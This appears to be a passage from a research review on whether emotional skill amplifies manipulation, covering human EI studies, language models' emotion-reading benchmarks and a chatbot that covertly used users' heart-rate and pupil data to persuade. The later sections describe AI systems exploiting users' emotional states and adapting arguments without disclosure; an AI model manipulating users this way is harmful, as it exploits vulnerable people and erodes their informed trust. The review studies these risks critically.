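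Davis and Nichols describe the direct link between EI and Machiavellianism as inconsistent, with some studies finding a moderate positive correlation and others none. One study they list, of 275 people, found a correlation of .29 overall but only .07 among women. In another, of 252 people, women with higher trait EI reported using Machiavellian tactics more. The review shows that these exceptions occur but can't show how typical they are, because Davis and Nichols set out to collect harmful effects of EI and kept only statistically significant results. They dropped fourteen studies that discussed such effects but found no significant ones.

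Miao and colleagues have the opposite problem. They write that their results should "put to rest" the idea of a clear positive link between EI and the dark triad, and for the average person in these studies they are probably right. But they also say that their findings give no support to the "dark side" of EI, which goes too far because a correlation between two traits can't show what happens when a person has both. Nagler (2014), for example, found in 594 people that narcissism and psychopathy changed how EI related to emotional manipulation. Readers should perhaps be wary of strong claims on either side. In *A meta-synthesis of emotional intelligence research*, Davis and Mahoney (2026) appraised 73 reviews and meta-analyses of EI for rigour and hype because nobody had critically examined their quality.

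These studies also cover a narrow group of people. Most samples in Tsirimokou and colleagues' list consist of university students, and women often outnumber men by two or three to one. Students have had little chance to practise manipulation on customers or employees, and few are likely to be extreme on any dark trait. Haag and colleagues studied working managers but also found no extreme cases. The pooled correlations are therefore weak evidence about professional fraudsters, who may be both highly skilled and highly Machiavellian.

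The manipulation questionnaires can't identify such people either. Davis and Nichols list one study in which 234 people rated their ability to manipulate others emotionally, and EI strongly predicted those ratings. But EI was also self-reported, so the finding could mean only that people who think they are good with emotions also think they are good at manipulation. Someone who scores high on the emotional manipulation scale may use flattery that convinces nobody, while a skilled manipulator may describe the same behaviour as being supportive.

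## Does emotional skill make people better at manipulating others?

Emotional skill seems to make people more manipulative mainly when they already want to manipulate. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because most studies ask people to describe their own behaviour. In the few that measure choices or money instead, emotionally skilled people sometimes took more for themselves and sometimes left more for others.

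### Skill and motive in one equation

To find out what EI adds when a person already has a dark trait, researchers fit an equation that includes the product of the two:

*manipulation = a + b(EI) + c(dark trait) + d(EI × dark trait)*

If both scores are standardised, 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Then a is the manipulation expected of someone average on both, b is the effect of EI for someone with an average dark trait, and c is the effect of the dark trait for someone with average EI. The effect of EI changes by d for each standard deviation increase in the dark trait. One more unit of EI therefore changes manipulation by b + d × (dark trait), and a positive d means that emotional skill amplifies a motive the person already has.

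As an invented example, suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.5, with manipulation scored from 0 to 10.

| | Low EI (−1) | High EI (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low dark trait (−1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| High dark trait (+1) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Higher EI goes with less manipulation among people low on the dark trait and more manipulation among people high on it. If the four groups are equally large, both EI columns average 3, so the overall correlation between EI and manipulation is zero. This could be why Austin and colleagues found no link between the two in 2007.

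d can be positive even if skill makes no one more manipulative. If b were −1 in the example, EI would reduce manipulation in both rows, but by less among people high on the dark trait. A 2014 study of 369 people, included in Davis and Nichols's review, found this pattern. People with higher trait EI were less inclined to worsen others' moods, and the link was much weaker among disagreeable people. Davis and Nichols count this as a dark effect of EI, but it could mean that EI does little to restrain disagreeable people.

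The manipulation questionnaires measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how often they succeed. If someone learned to read fear and then succeeded twice as often without trying more often, the questionnaires would also fail to detect the improvement.

### Generosity and harm

Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, tested whether the effect of emotion-regulation knowledge depends on a person's motives, both good and bad. Emotion-regulation knowledge means knowing how best to change an emotion so that a situation turns out well.

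Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes the two studies. In one, participants answered questions about their moral identity, or how central treating others with kindness and compassion is to their sense of self. They then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more improved a person's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People with a strong moral identity were more generous to the group, and the difference was larger among those who were good at regulating emotions.

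The other study looked at harm in 252 participants with an average age of 39. They took the MSCEIT and rated their agreement with Machiavellian statements, for example that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble. They also reported whether they had done things like publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian people reported treating colleagues worse, particularly if they had good emotion-regulation knowledge. On average, people with more of this knowledge didn't report doing more harm. Davis and Nichols describe the overall link between this knowledge and harm as negative in their table but absent in their text.

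The evidence is better for generosity than for harm, because participants in the lottery game made an actual choice, while those in the workplace study only reported past behaviour. Embarrassing a colleague in public also takes little emotional skill, and a skilled Machiavellian would probably use subtler methods. Nor is it manipulation in the sense used here, since it doesn't have to change what the colleague believes or does.

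Côté's explanation, quoted in Mindful's *The good and the bad of emotional intelligence*, is that guilt or compassion can hold Machiavellians back, and controlling those feelings frees them to act. On this account, managing their own emotions helps them far more than reading their victims' emotions does. Côté compares EI to verbal or mathematical skill, which people can also use for moral or selfish ends. If he is right, training all staff in EI may make the considerate ones kinder and the ruthless ones harsher. The Association for Psychological Science article therefore suggests combining such training with enforced rules on ethical conduct.

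### Self-reported manipulation

Nagler, Reiter and colleagues (*Is there a "dark intelligence"?*, 2014) fitted the equation to questionnaire answers from 594 people, most of them young women. Participants rated themselves on three emotional skills (expressing feelings, reading other people's, and controlling which feelings they show) and three social skills. They also completed the 2007 emotional manipulation scale. Pairing the six skills with three dark traits gave eighteen interactions to test.

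Four interactions were statistically significant, but in one of them the skill had no reliable link with manipulation at any level of the trait. In the other three, skill at controlling one's emotional displays was associated with more manipulation among people higher in narcissism or psychopathy, and skill at reading others' feelings was associated with more manipulation among people higher in psychopathy. Machiavellianism didn't interact with any of the skills, which is odd because Côté and colleagues found their effect with that trait.

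These effects are tiny. Each interaction explained at most about 1% of the variation in manipulation, while psychopathy alone explained about half (r = .71). Eighteen tests would also produce about one significant result by chance. People low in psychopathy may also reject nearly every statement on the manipulation scale. Their scores would then hardly vary, so almost anything that predicts manipulation would seem to matter more among people high in psychopathy.

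Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, improved on this by testing how well people read emotions instead of asking them. Their 198 German and 223 Chinese participants looked at photographs of eyes and chose which of four words best described each person's state of mind. People recognise emotions better in faces from their own group, so the researchers scored the Germans on Caucasian eyes and the Chinese on Asian eyes. They analysed men and women in each country separately.

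The table shows the three interactions that reached or nearly reached significance. Each slope is the difference in manipulation, on a five-point scale, between people who differ by one point on the dark trait. Good readers are one standard deviation above average on the eyes test.

| Group | Dark trait | Slope among average readers | Slope among good readers | p-value of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
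| German women | Narcissism | 0.19 | 0.50 | .001 |
| German women | Machiavellianism | 0.33 | 0.50 | .05 |
| German men | Psychopathy | 0.25 | 0.45 | .056 |

Dark traits went with more manipulation only in people who were at least average at reading eyes. Among people who read eyes poorly, none of the three slopes was significant. But three traits and four groups made twelve interactions to test, and only the one for narcissism would survive a correction for that many tests. The group of German men also had only 68 people.

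Schmitt and colleagues found no significant interactions in China. They cautiously suggest that people in a more collectivist culture may be less inclined to use emotional skill against each other. That explanation seems premature, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the groups differ. The translated questionnaires for manipulation and the dark traits also failed a check of whether they measured the same things in both countries.

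Other studies also disagree about sex differences. *The dark side of emotional intelligence* (Hyde, Grieve and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 765 employees, found that higher EI correlated with insincere manipulation at work only among women. But *The relationship between cognitive emotion regulation strategies and emotional manipulation*, a study of female students in health colleges, cites a meta-analysis in which the link between self-rated EI and manipulation was stronger among men.

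These studies give some support to a positive d, but their results differ on which trait and which skill produce it. The eyes test measured real skill, but the outcome was still self-reported, on a questionnaire with statements such as "I can use my emotional skills to make others feel guilty". A narcissist who knows he reads people well may simply be more willing to agree with such statements. Nagler and colleagues recommend that future studies observe manipulation directly and track its emotional effect on the targets, as far as ethics allow.

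### Advice to a fellow victim

In *The Relationship between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Interaction with Ostracized Others' Retaliation*, Nozaki and Koyasu (2013) measured what people did to influence someone else. The 80 Japanese students in their experiment believed they were playing an online game of catch with three others in the same room, but a computer controlled all three. For half the students, two of these players soon began throwing the ball only to each other, leaving out the student and the third.

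The four then played a bargaining game. One player proposed how to split 1,000 points with another, who could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. In the key rounds, one of the excluders offered 400 points to the other excluded player, who provisionally rejected the offer. The student, who had no points at stake, then advised that player whether to accept. Rejecting the offer would deprive the excluder of 600 points, but the player would lose the 400.

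Trait EI alone didn't predict the advice. Among the 40 excluded students, its link to the advice depended on how much they wanted revenge. Each extra point on the scale for handling other people's emotions raised the odds of recommending acceptance by about 17% for those who wanted little revenge, and lowered them by about 27% for those who wanted a lot. With desire for revenge in place of the dark trait in the equation, b was close to zero and d was not.

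Scientific American's *Using empathy to use people* describes the vengeful students as getting the other player to do their "(costly) dirty work". This makes the advice sound like exploitation, because the other player would lose 400 points to satisfy the student. But that player had already chosen to reject the offer, and Nozaki and Koyasu point out that recommending rejection also respects the player's wishes.

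The experiment has other weaknesses as a study of manipulation. The students rated their own EI, and they were advising a computer program, so nobody was influenced. EI also made no difference to how they judged the other players' feelings after the exclusion, so better reading of feelings probably doesn't explain the result. Nozaki and Koyasu suggest EI made no difference there because anyone could see the excluded player was upset.

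The students reported their desire for revenge after the game by rating statements, including one about whether they had tried to retaliate. In doing so, they may have been partly describing the advice they had just given. If so, the result could mean only that people with high trait EI are more consistent, or better at describing their own motives. The exact figures are also unreliable because the study had 40 people making two decisions each.

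### Who gains in a negotiation

Negotiation exercises measure success more directly, because each side gets a score. They also separate creating value (finding a deal that is better for both sides) from claiming value (getting a larger share of it).

Reading feelings could help people make deals that benefit both sides, and it could also help them exploit others. Suppose a seller sees a buyer relax when he mentions early delivery. If early delivery costs her little, she can offer it in return for a higher price and leave both of them better off. She can also work out that he is desperate and raise the price further.

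*Reading Your Counterpart* (Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, 2007) studied 82 pairs of business students in Singapore who negotiated a fictional sale of industrial light bulbs. Each pair had to settle four issues. On one, any gain for the buyer was an equal loss for the seller. On another, both wanted the same thing. Of the other two, one mattered more to the buyer and one to the seller, so both did best if each gave way on the issue they cared less about. The researchers paid the students according to the points they scored.

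Sellers who were better at recognising emotions in photographs of posed faces reached deals worth more in total and took a larger share for themselves. The paper's abstract doesn't report this advantage for buyers, so the benefit may depend on a person's role. The results also don't show how the sellers got their larger share. They may have lied about their costs, or known when to stop making concessions.

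This experiment measured performance more objectively than most earlier research on emotion reading at work. Elfenbein and colleagues pooled 18 studies with 1,232 people and found an average correlation of .20 between emotion recognition and performance. Most of these studies relied on ratings of performance by supervisors, colleagues or patients. People who read emotions well may be more likeable, which would improve their ratings even if they did the job no better. Likeability can't have inflated the points in the Singapore experiment in this way, although a buyer might still concede more to a seller he likes.

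The Program on Negotiation's *Emotional Intelligence in Negotiation* describes another study in which counterparts found negotiators with good emotion recognition more cooperative and likeable. Emotion recognition also predicted negotiation outcomes better than a general EI measure did. If these negotiators also claim more, as in Singapore, the people who give up the most may feel well treated, and their satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether the deal was fair.

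None of this proves that reading feelings caused the gains, since people who read feelings well may also be more intelligent or more attentive. Schlegel (2021) tested causation in *The effects of emotion recognition training on interpersonal effectiveness* by randomly assigning pairs of students to a short training in either emotion recognition or types of cloud. Each pair then negotiated as an employee and a recruiter. The pairs trained in emotion recognition divided the gains from the negotiation more equally.

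Schlegel trained both members of each pair, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that better readers exploit each other less. If the training helped weaker readers catch up, neither side would have had much advantage, and the outcomes would have become more equal even if everyone had used the skill to compete. A study that trained only one member of each pair would be more informative about exploitation.

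Emotionally skilled people claimed more for themselves in the Singapore study, where extra points meant extra pay, but those who cared about being kind claimed less in Côté and colleagues' lottery game. The results probably differ because the participants wanted different things, though the two studies also tested different skills.

### What carries over to a machine

The interaction between skill and goal should also hold for AI systems, for a reason that doesn't depend on these rather shaky human results. By Blackwell's theorem, a more informative reading of someone's feelings is at least as useful as a less informative one, whatever the goal. Greater accuracy can therefore make an AI system better at helping people or at exploiting them, depending on its goal.

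For an AI system, the goal set by its training and instructions replaces the dark trait in the equation. Suppose the invented numbers from the table applied to assistants, and nine in ten had a goal at −1 (helping the user) while one in ten had a goal at +1 (exploiting the user). One more unit of emotional skill would reduce manipulation by 0.5 in each helpful assistant and increase it by 0.5 in each exploitative one. Average manipulation would fall by 0.4, so a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that better emotion reading had made the product safer, even though users of the exploitative assistants would be worse off.

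Correlations between human traits, such as the slightly lower EI of people high in Machiavellianism, don't carry over to language models. A model's skill comes from training, but its goal comes from both training and instructions, so an operator may be able to give a highly skilled model a harmful goal by changing a few lines of its instructions. For the same reason, a model's high score on an EI test is no evidence that its goals are benign.

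Côté's explanation of his workplace result also fits AI models poorly, because it depends on a person suppressing guilt or compassion, which a model may not feel. Training to refuse manipulative requests may restrain a model instead, and reading users more accurately wouldn't obviously weaken that restraint.

The size of d in people isn't a useful estimate of its size in models. Most of these studies tested students with fairly ordinary levels of skill and dark traits, and a straight line fitted to their results could be badly wrong for a system that reads feelings much better. The negotiations were also between two people with similar abilities and something to gain, whereas a user who asks a model for help with a letter may not realise that she is negotiating.

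However, researchers can run a much cleaner experiment on a model than on people. They can't make a person more Machiavellian, but they can instruct the same model to help in some conversations and to sell in others. If they also tell the model the user's emotional state in a random half of each kind of conversation, comparing the four combinations would show whether this knowledge makes more difference when the goal is to exploit the user.

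## How well do language models read a user's feelings?

Language models outscore the average person on tests of emotional knowledge, and they identify a writer's emotions from text somewhat better than human strangers do. They still misjudge many individuals, especially people who keep their feelings to themselves. Test scores mostly measure how well a model knows the typical case, but an assistant set up to exploit an anxious user has to read that particular person correctly.

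### Scores on ability tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on five ability tests. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

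| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | Mostly names the feeling a situation is likely to cause | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, blends | Picks the two emotions that fit a longer description | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Picks the most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
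| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks a way to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

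The human average is a fairly low standard. Most of the validation samples were largely university students. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the tests, two of them in short form, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. On the blends test, the models scored about one standard deviation above the human mean, so if human scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six would match or beat them.

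The models may have seen some items in training, because the full item lists for the STEU and STEM are public. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models' lead was just as large on the Geneva regulation test, whose items are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and on average people found them as hard as the originals. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original scenario. The models therefore seem to have fairly general knowledge of how emotions work.

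Psychologists call this kind of understanding cognitive empathy and distinguish it from affective empathy, which is sharing the other person's feeling. Exploiting someone requires only cognitive empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that models did well on tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy.

### What short scenarios leave out

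Whoever writes a test item decides what the character feels and includes enough clues to work it out, but a real user may give none. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) also objects that tests like the STEU consist of single exchanges and assume Western norms about showing emotion.

A newer test covers hidden feelings directly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models. On the questions with fixed answers, the best model in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 57%, and GPT-5 averaged 54%. These figures aren't comparable with the 81% above, because the items are different and may simply be harder. The comparison between types of item is more informative. All nine models did worse when the speaker hid the emotion than when it was apparent,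 and the drop was steep in English:

| Model | Apparent emotion | Hidden emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% |

In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models read the reply as hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction. An assistant that made this mistake with a user would offer comfort to someone who was annoyed with it. The models also overestimated how serious a crisis was when the signals conflicted. Several rated a user at elevated risk because of complaints about work stress, even though the user was looking forward to a holiday.

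People often give few cues even when they aren't hiding anything. In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) tested models on transcripts of people talking on YouTube, mostly in short clips from videos such as book and film reviews. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed emotions and false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 on the original transcripts and 0.74 on versions that a model had rewritten to convey a particular emotion. Test scenarios resemble the rewritten versions because they are also written to convey a feeling.

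The third difficulty is that people don't always react in the typical way. A test that asks for the most likely feeling gives full marks for the typical answer, but a model that always gives that answer will misread everyone who reacts differently. An assistant could fix the mistake by asking the user a question, but a test with one prompt and one answer doesn't measure whether it would.

Reading a feeling correctly also doesn't guarantee a good reply. Lv and colleagues compared the models' replies in emotional conversations, and GPT-5 came eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese, partly because it tended to respond with lists of solutions. Across the nine models, English accuracy and overall conversation ratings were almost uncorrelated (about −.1). However, GPT-5 came second in English on regulating the user's emotions, which matters more for influence than sounding natural does.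 A model with a stilted tone may therefore still be able to steer a user's mood.

### Comparisons with the user's own report

Most researchers get the "correct" emotion for a text from readers rather than from its writer, and readers often disagree. In *Granularity paradox*, a study of GPT-5, five human annotators reached only fair to moderate agreement, with kappa between .38 and .46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Adding GPT-5 as a sixth annotator lowered agreement under four of the five sets of emotion labels. The lower agreement doesn't show whether GPT-5 or the annotators understood the writers better, because only the writers could say.

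For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or marked it "neutral". Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts. Six strangers also labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Li and colleagues combined the labels in each group of three by majority vote.

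| Readers | Share of labels that were right | Share of the author's emotions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Similar strangers | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Different strangers | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |

The models did better overall because they found more of the authors' emotions. When they named an emotion, they were wrong as often as the similar strangers were. The voting may also have exaggerated the models' lead, because people agreed with one another less than the models did, so fewer of the people's labels won a majority. The similar strangers did at least as well as the models on grief and sadness, which an exploiter would particularly want to notice.

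Everyone identified emotions well when the writer of a post used "happy" or "thank you". The failures included a post that introduced a pet dove with a smiley. Its writer had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some writers also labelled posts full of emotional language "neutral". Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

The labels that writers gave their own posts aren't perfect either. Writers marked what they believed the post expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and people write public posts partly to make an impression. Feelings could be easier to recognize in a private message to an assistant because the writer has less reason to try to impress anyone.

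*AttuneBench* (2026) instead has people talk with a model and annotate each turn, then scores other models on how well their readings match those annotations. This is closer to the anxious user's situation. But the tested models read conversations that people had with another model, so they can't ask those people what they meant.

Tests that score fine distinctions between emotions may understate how well models can read feelings for exploitation, because someone trying to influence a user may only need to know whether the user is upset. One of GPT-4.1's most common errors in the YouTube transcripts was mistaking joy for contentment, which would matter little to a salesman. When Jafari and colleagues used a scoring scheme that was lenient about near misses, GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 on the original transcripts.

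### Emotion representations inside a model

A model could also register a user's feelings without mentioning them in its reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for this in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern whose strength they could measure while the model processed other text.

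The vectors responded to feelings that users implied but didn't name. For example, "desperate" was active for a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. But a vector that is active on a message doesn't always represent the user's feelings. In another test, the user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 mg strengthened the "terrified" vector, although the user was still cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

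In dialogues, the model represented the current speaker's emotion with one set of patterns and the other party's emotion with another, nearly unrelated set. It did the same for conversations between two unnamed people, so these patterns aren't specific to users and assistants. The separation matters for exploitation because someone selling to a frightened customer has to keep track of her fear while sounding cheerful. The experiment shows that the model can still represent a user's fear while replying cheerfully, but not that it uses these patterns to exploit the user.

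The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting record of what a particular person feels, although the model can still use earlier messages. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it. It was right 76% of the time on held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A system that detects hidden feelings well in a laboratory test could fail with real users for the same reason.

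*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that the consistent patterns in Claude fit poorly with evidence that human emotions vary in the brain from one instance to the next. The paper's critique is about whether models have emotions, but it also matters for how well they read a user's. A model whose concept of fear is that consistent may recognise textbook fear more easily than a particular person's fear.

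*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) finds that models represent emotion internally without being specifically trained to, and warns that others could use these representations to manipulate users. A company with access to a model's internals might detect a user's distress even when the model's reply doesn't mention it. The company could then stop a sales pitch, or make one while the user is distressed.

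### Three meanings of "superhuman"

By early 2025, models were "superhuman" in the sense of outscoring the average test-taker, at least on written tests with fixed answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models also have a smaller advantage in reading feelings from strangers' posts. Neither result shows that models beat the most skilled people.

There is no good evidence that language models read a user's feelings better than people who know the user well. Li and colleagues' human readers were all strangers. Sharing the writer's age group, gender and race raised their F1 from 0.28 to 0.32, about a third of the way to the models' 0.40. A close friend knows far more, for instance that the user makes jokes when she is frightened. But friends have weaknesses too, and Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people misread others' feelings because they would rather not know. An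 experiment could test this by asking users what they feel, then having their partners and a model guess from the same messages.

The remaining meaning is the ability to use signals, or amounts of history, that no person could. Models can already take in that much history. According to *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Gemini 1.5 Pro can process up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far more than a friend could reread before answering a message. But more material doesn't guarantee a better reading. In that study, Gemini models' accuracy depended on whether they were judging gestures or voices, and they were biased towards positive emotions, which would be a serious flaw in a system looking for distress. Sensors could add heart rate or pupil size, but such data wouldn't necessarily make a model more persuasive.

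A user's history can also mislead a model. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models STEU and adapted STEM questions along with a stored user profile. The profile changed the models' emotional reasoning, even though the correct answers didn't depend on it. A model might, for example, assume that a wealthy user can't be worried about rent. But two years of the anxious user's messages could reveal that she writes curtly when she is frightened, which no test item about a typical person could include. None of these studies tested whether a model can learn this kind of pattern about a real user.

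## Does a model persuade better when it knows a person's state?

Information about a person's state can make a model more persuasive, but the experiments so far don't show that this is because the model reads emotions accurately. The most direct test gave a chatbot hidden measurements of people's heart rates and pupils. Other researchers have told models what a target knows, values or is vulnerable to, which isn't a reading of the target's feelings.

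### Hidden heart-rate and pupil data

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now a rather old model. The headset had a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that tracked pupil size, so it felt the same to wear whether or not the chatbot received the measurements.

Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. Each then picked four topics on which they held a clear position and spoke aloud with the chatbot about each one for six to eight minutes. The chatbot argued the opposite view in at most two sentences at a time. After each conversation, participants rated their agreement again and how persuasive the chatbot had been.

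The chatbot received the measurements in two of the four conversations. With each of the person's replies, it received data on how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message appeared, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't know about any of this during the first two conversations, one with the measurements and one without. The experimenter then told them, and they had one more of each kind.

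In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average with the measurements and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Slightly more people had the conversations in one order than in the other, and correcting for this gave a difference of 1.34 points. Even with the measurements, the average rating was just below the scale's midpoint of 4.

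Opinions also moved more when the chatbot had the measurements. The table covers all four conversations, including the two after the announcement. It leaves out three conversations in which the person started with a neutral opinion, because the chatbot had no opposite side to argue.

| Change in opinion | With measurements | Without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the chatbot | 25 | 12 |
| None | 16 | 28 |
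| Away from the chatbot | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 46 |

People moved toward the chatbot in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% without. With the measurements, they moved an average of 0.57 points more on the seven-point scale, and the odds of moving toward the chatbot were 3.2 times as high (confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). If the true rate without measurements is 26%, that interval allows a rate with them of anywhere from about 35%, which would be a modest advantage, to 71%, which would be an enormous one. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate effects, so the true figure is probably nearer the low end.

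Participants re-rated each topic straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether the changes lasted. The topics were also everyday matters of opinion with no money at stake, unlike the anxious user's loan.

### Data and instructions together

The two versions of the chatbot differed in their instructions as well as the measurements. Only one was told to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the result. Telling a model to pay attention to how a person feels may improve its arguments even if the sensor doesn't work.

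A pilot test gives some idea of how the measurements and the instructions each affected the replies. Five people supplied 63 statements made while their heart rates were raised, and the researchers generated replies with and without them. Four judges, who didn't know which version each reply came from, marked whether it adapted to the speaker's emotion.

| | With instructions | Without instructions |
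|---|---|---|
| With measurements | 251 of 252 judgements | 7 of 252 |
| Without measurements | 38 of 252 | 18 of 252 |

Neither part had much effect alone. This makes it less likely that the instructions produced the whole effect in the main experiment, but the judges were looking for adaptation, not persuasiveness. Visible adaptation also doesn't mean that the model identified anyone's state correctly. A raised pulse can come from anger, enthusiasm or the effort of speaking, and a model told to adapt to it will adapt to whichever it guesses. In the main experiment, the researchers didn't compare the model's guesses with what participants felt.

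The chatbot also argued in a different style when it had the measurements. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. For example, one reply with the measurements flatly asserted that AI tools weaken students' critical thinking, while one without them asked two rhetorical questions, the first about whether the value of art is limited to human creation. Conversations with the measurements were also slightly shorter.

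People may simply have found the blunter chatbot more convincing. If so, a developer could get the same result by telling every chatbot to ask fewer questions, without knowing anyone's state. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the blunter style explains the ratings.

### After participants learned of the sensing

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The reported averages imply that persuasiveness ratings then fell by about 1.5 points for the chatbot with measurements and 0.5 for the one without. The advantage from the measurements shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. Participants expected both chatbots to be reading them, so the 0.5-point drop is a rough estimate of the effect of that expectation alone.

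People's opinions still moved toward the chatbot's about as much after the announcement as before it. Wei and colleagues also found no significant change in how much the measurements helped, though with so few participants they could easily have missed one. If these results hold, disclosure makes people think less of a chatbot without making them harder to persuade.

One reason may be that the announcement gave people little information they could use. They learned that the chatbot had their signals, but not which replies the signals had shaped or how. One participant who knew about the sensing said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

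The order of the conversations makes these results uncertain. People can't forget an announcement, so the conversations without it always came first. By the third conversation, participants might have been tired, or bored with a chatbot that contradicted everything they said. To separate a gradual decline from a sudden one, Wei and colleagues fitted a straight-line trend across the four conversations plus a jump at the announcement. They estimated a drop of 1.57 points at the announcement and no significant trend. The average ratings, after adjusting for the measurements, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12, which looks more like a reaction to the announcement than growing boredom.

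However, four averages can't rule out every other explanation. Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion knowledge would predict the drop, but nobody asked participants whether they had recognised a tactic. In a better experiment, a random half of the participants would learn about the sensing at the start and the other half only at the end.

Wei and colleagues recommend that products show a persistent signal whenever a model is using data about the user's state, keep a record of what the model received, and let users turn the adaptation off without losing the service. They also specify that turning it off should remove the instructions as well as the data, because otherwise the model would keep trying to infer the user's state from her words alone.

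### Empathy that customers notice

A chatbot can also reveal that it is reading someone's feelings by mentioning them. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested this in three customer service experiments, one of which used a live language model, published in *MIS Quarterly*. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), customers often reacted badly when a chatbot acknowledged and mirrored their frustration. Psychologists call this reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. These customers thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service, and Yin says such empathy can undermine trust.

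The same empathetic words work better from a person than from a chatbot. University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) reports that empathy from human employees still helped in these experiments. Customers seem to have objected more to the idea of a machine detecting their mood than to the sympathy itself.

Neither article gives the size of these effects, and other researchers have found the opposite. In the *No Hard Feelings* experiment, people who tried to solve a service problem with an empathic AI assistant were more satisfied and less verbally aggressive, especially when the service failed, which is where Han and colleagues found harm. In *Empathic chatbots*, Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée (2025) had already written that the evidence was mixed on whether such chatbots improve customers' experience. The outcome may depend on the wording, or on whether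 customers expect a machine to notice their mood.

These experiments tested the effect of a chatbot expressing empathy, which is different from using a reading of someone's state to choose an argument. The chatbot in the virtual-reality study was instructed not to mention the signals, and participants rated it more persuasive. A company selling loans could likewise train its assistant to detect a customer's worry without ever mentioning it. Reactance would then mostly work against assistants that are open about what they have detected, including those built only to help.

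### A game that rewards knowing the target

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, made a cleaner comparison between persuaders who are told a target's state and persuaders who must find it out. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. The states in their experiments were the target's knowledge and values, not emotions, so the results apply to emotion reading only by analogy.

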